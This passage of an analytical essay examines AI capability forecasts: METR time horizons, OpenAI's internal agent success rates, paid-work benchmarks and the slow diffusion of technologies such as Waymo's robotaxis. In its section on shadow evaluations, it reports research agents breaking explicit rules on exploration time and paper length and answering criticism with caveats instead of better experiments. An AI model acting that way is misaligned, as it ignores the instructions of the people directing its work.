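The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their projects well, so it isn't a good estimate for newcomers or later models. The developers' mistaken belief matters more widely because many claims about AI's benefits come from asking users. A later METR survey of 349 technical workers found that they typically thought AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that increase.

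METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools (METR, 2026). Returning developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero change.

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers declined to take part rather than do some of their work without AI. If the people and tasks that benefit most from AI are missing, the trial will underestimate the benefit. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. It is redesigning the study.

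### The critics and METR's answers

Witkin argues that the time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR largely agrees about the tasks. In its explanation of the chart, it warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

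The objection about the sample is partly right. METR timed its own employees on the shortest tasks, and most of the contractors for the longer ones had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But the biases don't all favour AI. Unfamiliarity with a project makes people slower, so tasks seem longer and models seem more capable. Counting only successful attempts has the opposite effect, because it leaves out people who gave up after several hours. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people they had timed, the human 50% horizon was only about 1.5 hours. They blame this partly on a payment scheme that encouraged people to give up early.

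A bias that affects all tasks equally moves the trend up or down but leaves the doubling time unchanged. Kwa and colleagues expect the trend to lead to agents that can do days or weeks of software work within a decade, even if their measurements are off by a factor of ten. Errors that affect some tasks more than others are more serious because they can change the doubling time. For SWE-bench Verified, people estimated task lengths instead of timing them, and they seem to have greatly underestimated the easiest tasks. Four tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes took METR's contractors between 8 and 84 minutes. With these estimates, the horizon appeared to double every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. METR's longest tasks now have the fewest measured times, so a similar error could be distorting the most recent part of the trend.

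In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the main problem with generative AI is its unreliability, and that the chart includes no data at 95% or 99%. He also notes that software engineers may oversee projects for months or years, far longer than any of METR's tasks.

METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A few faulty tasks could also invalidate the result, because even a model that made no mistakes would fail them. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes, but there is little reason to trust the curve that far from the measured points.

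METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively in the 2025 paper. That is reasonable evidence about the long-run trend, but it helps less in judging a new model. When Opus 4.5 set its record at 50%, its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

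## Forecasts from test scores against results on real work

METR wrote or chose its tasks to test models. OpenAI's agents also do work that researchers need finished, and in November 2026 the company published estimates of how often they complete this work on their own. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Forecasters can use these figures to compare the length of task that test scores suggest a model can do with the length it completes inside a research organisation.

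### How OpenAI estimated success

Everyday research tasks have no answer key and no measured human completion time. In September 2026, OpenAI explained how it had dealt with this in an earlier set of figures. An AI classifier judged the results of tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would need.

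Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours the agents, because a task with a clear result is also easier for an agent to check as it works. The September figures also counted a task as a success even if a researcher stepped in to help, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed this help at least once. The November rates are for work that agents did on their own, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

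The rates vary greatly with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's November report with others from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some categories overlap.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
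| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

The lowest rate is for programming, which is surprising because AI developers have so many checkable programming tasks to train models on. Code that serves models has to fit into a large existing system, and a program that passes its own tests can still break something elsewhere. Task length may also explain part of the differences between rates, if checking on a training run usually takes less time than writing serving code.

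OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Suppose agents did only two things, monitoring training runs and writing serving code, with the success rates in the table. If monitoring grew from a fifth of their tasks to half, their overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52%, even though they had not improved at either task.

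There is some evidence of a shift in that direction. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents more for every kind of activity, especially for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. They also gave agents longer and more demanding tasks, which could lower the success rate within each band of task lengths. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

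The agents can be useful even with a success rate below 50%. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. A researcher can start several agents at once and discard what fails, but this works only if the failures are easy to spot, and often they aren't. TechRadar reports that assignments that appear finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

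### Naam's comparison

On 21 November, three days after OpenAI's report, Naam compared the internal results with what test scores imply. His comparison uses the 80% horizon. It requires two conversions because OpenAI publishes success rates rather than horizons, and METR can no longer measure the best models reliably.

One can estimate a horizon from OpenAI's data by fitting a curve to the success rates for tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve reaches 80%. One can also estimate a horizon from test scores by fitting the relation between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and horizons measured by METR, using models that have both, and then applying it to a newer model's ECI score.

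Naam gives his results as multiples of the horizons inside OpenAI and Google. His figures imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The last column of the table follows from those two numbers, except 26.7 hours, which is Naam's own figure.

| Basis of the forecast | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
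| ECI scores of the same models | 33 | 41 | 6 to 7 hours |
| The original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 | 17 to 22 hours |
| ECI scores at the frontier on 1 September | 133 | 177 | 26.7 hours |

The multiples of 33 and 41 compare the horizon of each company's models at work with the horizon that the same models' test scores suggest. The multiples of 133 and 177 compare the companies' internal results with the best test performance of any model, so they also include the gap between the models behind the internal data and the frontier. That gap adds a factor of about four, which is eight months of progress at a doubling time of four months. This is a surprisingly long lag for companies whose researchers can use models before release. The smaller multiples are therefore the better measure of how far tests overstate ability.

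Test-based estimates for September were slightly above what AI 2027 projected. If Naam's conversion is right, the scenario has been roughly accurate on benchmarks so far, and the error comes from treating benchmark hours as hours of research work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved.

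### Why the 80% level matters so much

No kind of work in OpenAI's breakdown reaches 80% success. An internal 80% horizon therefore describes very short tasks, much shorter than the two-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI highlighted, and it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

The two published rates are enough for a rough check. If they apply to tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two bands on a logarithmic scale, a curve of METR's type gives these horizons:

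| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's multiples imply. But the gap between tests and work is much smaller at 50% success. METR has generally found 50% horizons to be four to six times as long as 80% horizons, so a model with a test-based 80% horizon of 6.6 hours should have a 50% horizon of about 26 to 40 hours. That is 12 to 18 times OpenAI's internal figure, compared with 33 times at the 80% level.

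The choice of level matters even more for Naam's second claim, that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The rough check supports this for the period since March, when a four-month doubling time would have produced 3.4-fold growth. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over that period, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the recent trend on tests but faster than METR's long-run average of about seven months.

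In those seven months, the agents' success rate nearly tripled on four-to-eight-hour tasks and doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks. Yet their failure rate on the longer tasks fell only from 87% to 65%. The same agents have therefore improved quickly for a researcher who wants an occasional success from many attempts, but little for one who wants to hand over a job and stop thinking about it. Forecasters have to specify which kind of use they mean.

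The estimates for 80% are also less certain than those for 50%. In October, the 50% horizon fell within the range of the two bands, but the 80% horizon was far below that range, so a small change in the success rate in either band would move it a lot. A change in which tasks researchers delegate could also alter the slope of the curve. The evidence that agents are unreliable at real research work is therefore stronger than the evidence that their reliability has stopped improving.

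### Testing the objections

Naam lists three objections to his comparison: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

Converting ECI scores to time horizons adds a lot of uncertainty. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart on the index, and METR's estimates of their 50% horizons are about 5.5 doublings apart, so one doubling corresponds to 4.4 points. From o1 to GPT-5, a doubling corresponds to only 3.5 points. For GPT-6 Astra's score of 167, the first rate gives a 50% horizon of about 43 hours and the second about 83. If the 80% horizon is a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizon, it is between 7 and 21 hours. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours for the frontier is above this range. All these figures assume that the relation between ECI scores and horizons still holds for models whose horizons METR can't measure well.

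A gap remains even without the ECI. In February 2026, METR measured a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is more than five times OpenAI's internal figure for October, even though OpenAI's researchers had eight more months of progress to draw on. METR's margin of error runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the multiple could be anything from about 2 to 30, which makes the direction of Naam's finding more certain than its size.

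If Anthropic is ahead, that could explain why the frontier looks so far beyond OpenAI's and Google's internal results, but not the multiples of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with test scores for the same models. Its agents' test performance might still carry over to real work better than its competitors', but Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam reports that METR examined internal Anthropic data and found that the models were accelerating AI progress, but that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

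Impossible tasks could have a larger effect. People have completed METR's timed tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done or that needs a permission the agent lacks. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, an invented figure, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Removing those tasks would raise the October success rates from 46% to 58% and from 35% to 44%. In the rough check, the 80% horizon would then be 44 minutes instead of 16, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 12-fold. Some impossible requests should stay in the measurement, though, because a good colleague would notice the problem and say so early.

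Another possible explanation is that the amount of work done in an hour differs between the two measurements. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know their own systems, one hour on its scale could correspond to many hours on METR's. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 5 to 18 reduces it to roughly 2- to 7-fold. The difference in familiarity, together with a fair number of impossible tasks, could account for most or all of the gap.

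That would mean METR's measurements are correct, but forecasts based on them could still be wrong. A company that expects a model with a 16-hour horizon to do two days of an employee's work will be disappointed, whether because its tasks are messier than the test's or because the hours are counted differently. METR has warned against interpreting the horizon this way.

If the gap stayed fixed, the forecast progress would only arrive later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months and almost three years if each takes seven. Only a growing gap would justify Naam's stronger conclusion that the charts are badly wrong about the future rate of progress. So far, the evidence that the gap is growing comes mainly from the 80% level.

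### Two tests built from paid work

Office work outside AI companies needs its own tests, and two of the best known produced very different results when they appeared in autumn 2025. In OpenAI's GDPval, models produce single pieces of work from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare each piece with a human expert's version, without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

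The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for clients in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version of the work. The best agent at launch met that standard on six projects (2.5%).

These scores are about a year old, and newer models should do better on both tests. But the difference between the scores is still useful, because both tests measured agents from the same few months on work with a market price. Someone who looked only at GDPval in 2025 could have concluded that AI was about to match professionals, while the Remote Labor Index results suggested that it could do almost none of their paid projects.

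Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap. In GDPval, the model receives a clear request and the files it needs, and produces one document or other piece of work. A freelance project often requires many connected files, specialised software and repeated checks of how the result looks or sounds. A client may reject an otherwise good project because one file is unusable. Length also matters. The average freelance project took a person almost 30 hours, compared with about seven for the average GDPval task.

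The standard of success also differs. GDPval counts a document slightly worse than the expert's as a loss, even if a client would have accepted it. A document that looks better can win despite an error that someone would discover only by using it. Neither score measures the share of jobs that AI can do.

### Research questions with no answer key

Agents have also attempted complete research projects. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe "shadow evaluations". They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave those questions to agents. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars for model use and computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The original researchers, who had spent months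 on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

They rejected both. The agents could do the engineering, and the reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive. But the agents quickly dropped those directions because of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.

Lack of resources wasn't the cause, since both agents stopped hours before the deadline with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, though their instructions encouraged them to use it. They also had AI tools to review their drafts, which identified many of the problems that the authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of running better experiments. They also broke explicit rules on exploration time and paper length.

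Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, but they disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lack creativity, while others think they became locked into an early view and couldn't use criticism productively. The second problem might be easier to fix, for example with a better scaffold (the software around a model that manages its notes, budget and reviews). A commenter on the study says many of the failures could be due to the scaffold as much as to the model.

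Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, as well as their own reputation for scepticism about rapid self-improvement in AI. To counter that, they recruited collaborators with different expectations.

The rejections are consistent with METR's chart. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. If METR's curve applied that far beyond its data, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a success rate of roughly 3% to 7% on a task of that length, so two failures would be expected. The logs also show, as a success rate can't, that the agents went wrong on the first day, when deciding which ideas deserved more work.

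## Why useful technologies spread slowly

Even if the agents had written papers that the reviewers accepted, other laboratories would still have had to learn to use the agents, decide how far to trust them and reorganize their own work. Step 5, from ability at real work to economic value, consists largely of such changes, and some researchers expect them to take decades however fast the models improve.

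Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this view in a 2025 essay, AI as Normal Technology. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society the way earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet did. They also argue that many of the limits on AI's effects lie outside the AI systems, so better models would not remove them. How well a new model performs is therefore not evidence for or against their view.

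### Four stages with different speeds

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, divides the path from research to economic effect into four stages. The table extends an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, and takes its limits and measures from Narayanan's conference slides of the same title.

| Stage | Example in law | What limits the pace | How to measure it |
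|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A new language model | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas | Benchmarks |
| Product development | A legal research tool that uses the model | The tool has to work reliably, not just impressively | Experiments on whether users work better with it |
| Adoption | Lawyers start using the tool | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
| Reorganisation | Firms change how they train juniors and bill clients | Many people have to agree on new structures, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

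Slow adoption also slows the next round of invention, because developers learn what is wrong with a product by watching people use it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts AlphaZero, which needed three hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about twenty years of development and field trials.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having access to a product is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then began selecting the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose sharply. The earlier low use was therefore partly due to a fault in the product, which OpenAI fixed with one release, and not only to people's habits.

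### Rebuilding around the technology

A new technology often yields benefits only after its users make other investments, which economists call complementary. The standard example is the electrification of factories. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* recounts that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station, dynamos were widespread but no gain appeared in productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David explained this delay in 1990.

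In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and arranged the machines around them. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved them little.

The large gains from electricity came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Machines could then be arranged in the order they were used, in a lighter single-storey building, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory and managers who knew how to run it, so owners whose steam plants still worked had good reason to wait.

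A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that switched to electric power but kept its old drive shafts. To get more from the chatbot, the firm may have to reorganise its files, decide who checks the drafts, retrain people and stop billing by the hour.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use the term "productivity J-curve" for the way such investments distort productivity statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving clients and redesign the firm's procedures around AI. Output falls to $9 million a year, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The new procedures have value, but national accounts mostly leave out such assets. In the third year, all 100 employees return to client work and produce $12 million. Measured productivity is now 20% above its starting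 level, although part of the gain is a return on the two years of uncounted investment. On a chart, the firm's measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

The J-curve makes early statistics hard to interpret because we would expect flat or falling productivity both from a valuable technology in its investment phase and from a useless one. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain weak figures should therefore be able to identify the investments and say roughly when they should raise productivity.

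### The slowest part of a job

Suppose half of a ten-hour job consists of work that AI does ten times faster. That half now takes half an hour and the other half still takes five hours, so the job as a whole gets only 1.8 times faster. The general formula is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that AI affects and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

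| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Whole job if that part is 10 times faster | Whole job if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Better AI does little for the first row, because even infinite speed would only raise the figure from 1.8 to 2. Using AI for more of the job would help much more. The calculation also assumes that the worker can spend the saved time on the other half of the job. If another department does that half and can't hire, drafts pile up there and the firm finishes no more jobs than before.

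The same reasoning applies to whole economies. The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and people still want the two in equal proportion, the economy only about doubles. Writing shrinks from half of all working time to about 1%, and nearly everyone works in construction. The economist William Baumol noticed this pattern in the 1960s. Prices fall in sectors where productivity rises quickly, and the slower sectors take up a growing share of spending, as health care and education have.

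Charles Jones and other economists study this with weak-link models, in which output depends most on the tasks that people do worst. A simple version with two equally important tasks is

Y = (½ × x^ρ + ½ × y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- Y is output, and x and y are the amounts of each task that workers and machines complete. All three start at 1.
- ρ describes how well one task can replace the other. It is negative if they are poor substitutes and positive if they are good ones.

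If AI raises x to 10 and leaves y at 1, output rises to 1.8 when ρ is −1, as before. When ρ is −3, output rises only to 1.26, and even an unlimited amount of x would add almost nothing more. When ρ is 0.5, output rises to 4.3 and can keep rising without limit as x grows. The value of ρ depends on how easily x can replace y. A cheap video call can replace some business trips, but legal advice can't replace a roof. Forecasters who disagree about AI and growth often disagree about ρ without saying so.

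Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply the argument to research. In a passage that The Gradient quotes, they suggest that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." If AI reads every paper in biology overnight but people still have to pipette the samples, the pipetting sets the pace. (AI research has bottlenecks of its own, such as computing power for experiments.)

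Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI tends to speed up parts of the work that aren't the bottleneck. Earlier software already made searching, copying and calculating fast, so the remaining delays often come from rules or other outside constraints. Faster work can also cancel itself out when two sides compete. A lawyer quoted by The Gradient recalls that in the 1970s a multimillion-dollar deal could fit on 15 pages because retyping was a nuisance. He expects AI to put a thousand unlikely cases into the first draft, which the two sides will then argue over for weeks.

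### Trust, permission and unwritten knowledge

Good test results may not persuade a buyer who would be held responsible for a tool's mistakes. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation. But in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to the original essay. After that, a hospital has reason to run its own trial before buying the next tool, which takes time.

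Doctors also face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices. Lawyers face similar constraints. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that laws against practising without a licence may keep consumers from using AI for legal help even when the AI is good enough. Such rules protect people from bad advice but also protect lawyers from competition, and a model's test scores don't resolve either issue. Institutions can delay a technology for decades even when nobody doubts that it works. Air traffic control still relies on equipment from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

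Another obstacle is that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down. The writer Dan Wang compares this to cooking, where a detailed recipe and a good kitchen are not enough for someone who has never cooked. Employees know which client needs a phone call and which official form nobody reads, but a model can't learn this from the internet. METR's contractors were so much slower than the code's maintainers partly because they lacked this kind of knowledge. An AI system could learn these things on the job, but the organisation would first have to trust it enough to let it work there.

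### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have faced all these obstacles, and their record is long enough to show which ones mattered at each stage. The Gradient reports that Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars that industry insiders had made since 1960. By 2023, 27 had reached their target dates, and all of those were wrong.

Most of that delay came from the technology. In 2007, self-driving cars did well in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, and companies began to invest billions. Sixteen years later, the cars had driven millions of miles without anyone at the wheel but were still not ready for general use. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) explains that engineers could find the next problem only after solving the last one. A car had to stay in its lane before it could get far enough to encounter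 windblown rubbish, and it had to learn not to stop for rubbish before it could drive enough miles to encounter a fire crew. Nobody had planned for pranksters who disabled the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or for the car that drove into wet concrete.

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, grew fast once its cars worked. It went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and from a few markets to 15, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Weekly rides therefore doubled about every seven months. Waymo claims that its cars have 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions than human drivers on the same routes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

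But rare situations continued to cause trouble. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded road, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). In May the company stopped all freeway rides to improve how its cars handle construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, after cars had driven into freeway work zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Freeway rides resumed at the end of July. On 5 November, three more cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Within a week, California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways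 after ban in California*, 2026).

Waymo says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Even if all 13 cases had happened in one week, the cars would have handled the zones correctly about 99.98% of the time. Most of those zones are probably on city streets, so the failure rate on freeways could be much higher. The overall success rate is far above the 50% or 80% used in forecasts based on METR's tests, but it wasn't high enough to keep road workers behind the barriers safe. A regulator imposed the November ban, but the underlying cause was a technical fault that Waymo had been trying to fix since spring.

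In New York, by contrast, state law requires a licensed driver to keep a hand on the wheel. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis outside New York City because the legislature wouldn't support it, according to Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026). Groups representing drivers had objected that it threatened jobs as well as safety. The city allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars, each with a person behind the wheel. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that in June the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions were still keeping the commercial service out.

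Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis after a union of 70,000 app drivers objected (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). Better software could ease concerns about safety, but it would not ease drivers' fear of being replaced.

The economics of the service are also unsettled. Hubbard (2026) analyses California's data for July to September in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier, but its national ridership has grown much faster than that since 2024. Almost 48% of its miles had no passenger, up from 41% in the previous quarter. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or sent cars to prepare new areas that it couldn't serve until the state approved a large expansion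 in August. Its remote staff also had to help a car about once every 200 miles, whether or not anyone was in it.

Technical problems account for most of the wait for driverless taxis before about 2024 and for the freeway suspensions since. Politics explains most of the delay in New York and Massachusetts, where Waymo would otherwise offer the service it already runs elsewhere. The comparison with office work has limits, because office errors are rarely fatal and no state issues permits for chatbots.

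### The case for faster diffusion

Critics of this view point out that factories had to wait for power stations, wires and motors, whereas anyone with a phone can use a new AI model on the day of its release. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology concedes that instant deployment is new and has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But they think it mainly feels faster, because people now have to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as it comes out. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million.

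Software delivery may speed up adoption more than slightly, because it removes nearly all the physical investment on the user's side and lets the product keep improving after people have adopted it. When the Waymo car drove into the flood, the company restricted the whole fleet's operations the same day, which no maker of electric motors could do. But software can also spread defects quickly, and regulators estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect. Other causes of slow adoption also remain, including retraining, liability and the half of the job that AI doesn't do.

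A stronger reply is that AI can help to install itself, which could reduce the complementary investment a firm has to make. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, but an AI agent can write the code that connects it to a firm's old databases, turn recorded meetings into written procedures and teach employees how to use it. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies required people to restructure the job. People still do much of the installation work. OpenAI, for example, sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

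If AI took over that work, the dip in the J-curve would be shallower and shorter. Unwritten knowledge would also be less of an obstacle, at least where employees can explain it when asked. But persuading managers, negotiating with staff and waiting for regulators would still slow installation. If these take up half of a six-year reorganisation, and AI does the technical half ten times faster, the reorganisation still takes 3.3 years.

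The most far-reaching reply is that a system able to replace a whole worker would fit into a firm's existing organisation. Firms have to reorganise around a tool because it does only part of a job. This system could read the same emails, attend the same meetings and ask the same questions as a new employee, and firms already know how to give an employee access, instructions and a supervisor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed that it could pick up unwritten knowledge on the job, and that the firm could then copy it along with what it had learned.

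Such a system would remove the bottleneck within a job. This would also explain why slow effects so far are a poor guide to later ones, since going from 90% to 99% coverage in the table of speed-ups raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI belongs with past technologies. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

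The reply depends on an ability that models have not yet shown, even in OpenAI's own research. People have also misjudged what a job involves. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but job advertisements for radiologists reached a record in 2021. Narayanan notes in his slides that no particular skill seems to explain this, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Even if AI could do whole jobs, bottlenecks between jobs would remain. An economy with unlimited architects would still need builders, and a licensing board could reject an AI doctor even if it performed perfectly.

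Finally, entrepreneurs can start new firms with a few people and many agents, instead of converting old ones, and take customers from slower competitors. Second Thoughts mentions Uber, which grew while ignoring taxi laws. Countries with little regulation could also give new firms room to grow. This is a serious challenge to any forecast based on how long existing companies take to reorganise, because a new firm has no old procedures or equipment to replace. Competition may also weaken regulation, once enough voters have used a service and want to keep it.

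New firms still need customers who trust them, and in many fields they need a licence. Waymo built its business around self-driving from the start, and it still has no commercial service in New York. If this is right, AI should spread fastest in businesses such as software and online advertising, where new firms need little permission and it is easy for customers to switch and for firms to fix mistakes. Hospitals, courts and construction should change much later, even if they use the same models.

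## What firms and official statistics show

AI's effects are easiest to trace in software, because developers adopted AI tools early and their work leaves a record at every stage, from the first line of code to the product people download. The evidence for the rest of the economy is thinner, and consists mainly of what firms pay for AI, what their managers report about the results, and official figures on output per hour. In both cases, the gains shrink between spending on AI and economic results.

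### Spending and use

The best-documented sign of demand comes from Anthropic, which filed a prospectus for its first public share sale in October 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), the company's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. It reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months, and they include over half of the Fortune 500.

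Growth has since slowed. Second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), about 2.4 times the first quarter's. For the third quarter, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives $16.8 billion, a Bloomberg figure that is not in the prospectus. Revenue therefore rose 45% in three months, and at that rate it would still more than quadruple in a year. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $67 billion a year, not far below the $80 billion or so that Anthropic would need to keep its compute spending at half of revenue.

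Revenue measures what customers are willing to pay. They presumably expect a benefit, but a firm can pay for a year of trials before it knows whether it will get one. Anthropic also gets about a quarter of its revenue from just five customers.

Use of AI agents is spreading mainly among large firms. In the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

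Even firms that are scaling agents rarely do so throughout the organisation. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that McKinsey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, 36% of them from the larger organisations. Combined with the shares above, that split implies that about 28% of all respondents were scaling agents somewhere. But only 12% were doing so in IT, the department where scaling was most common, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

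### One company's attempt to double its output

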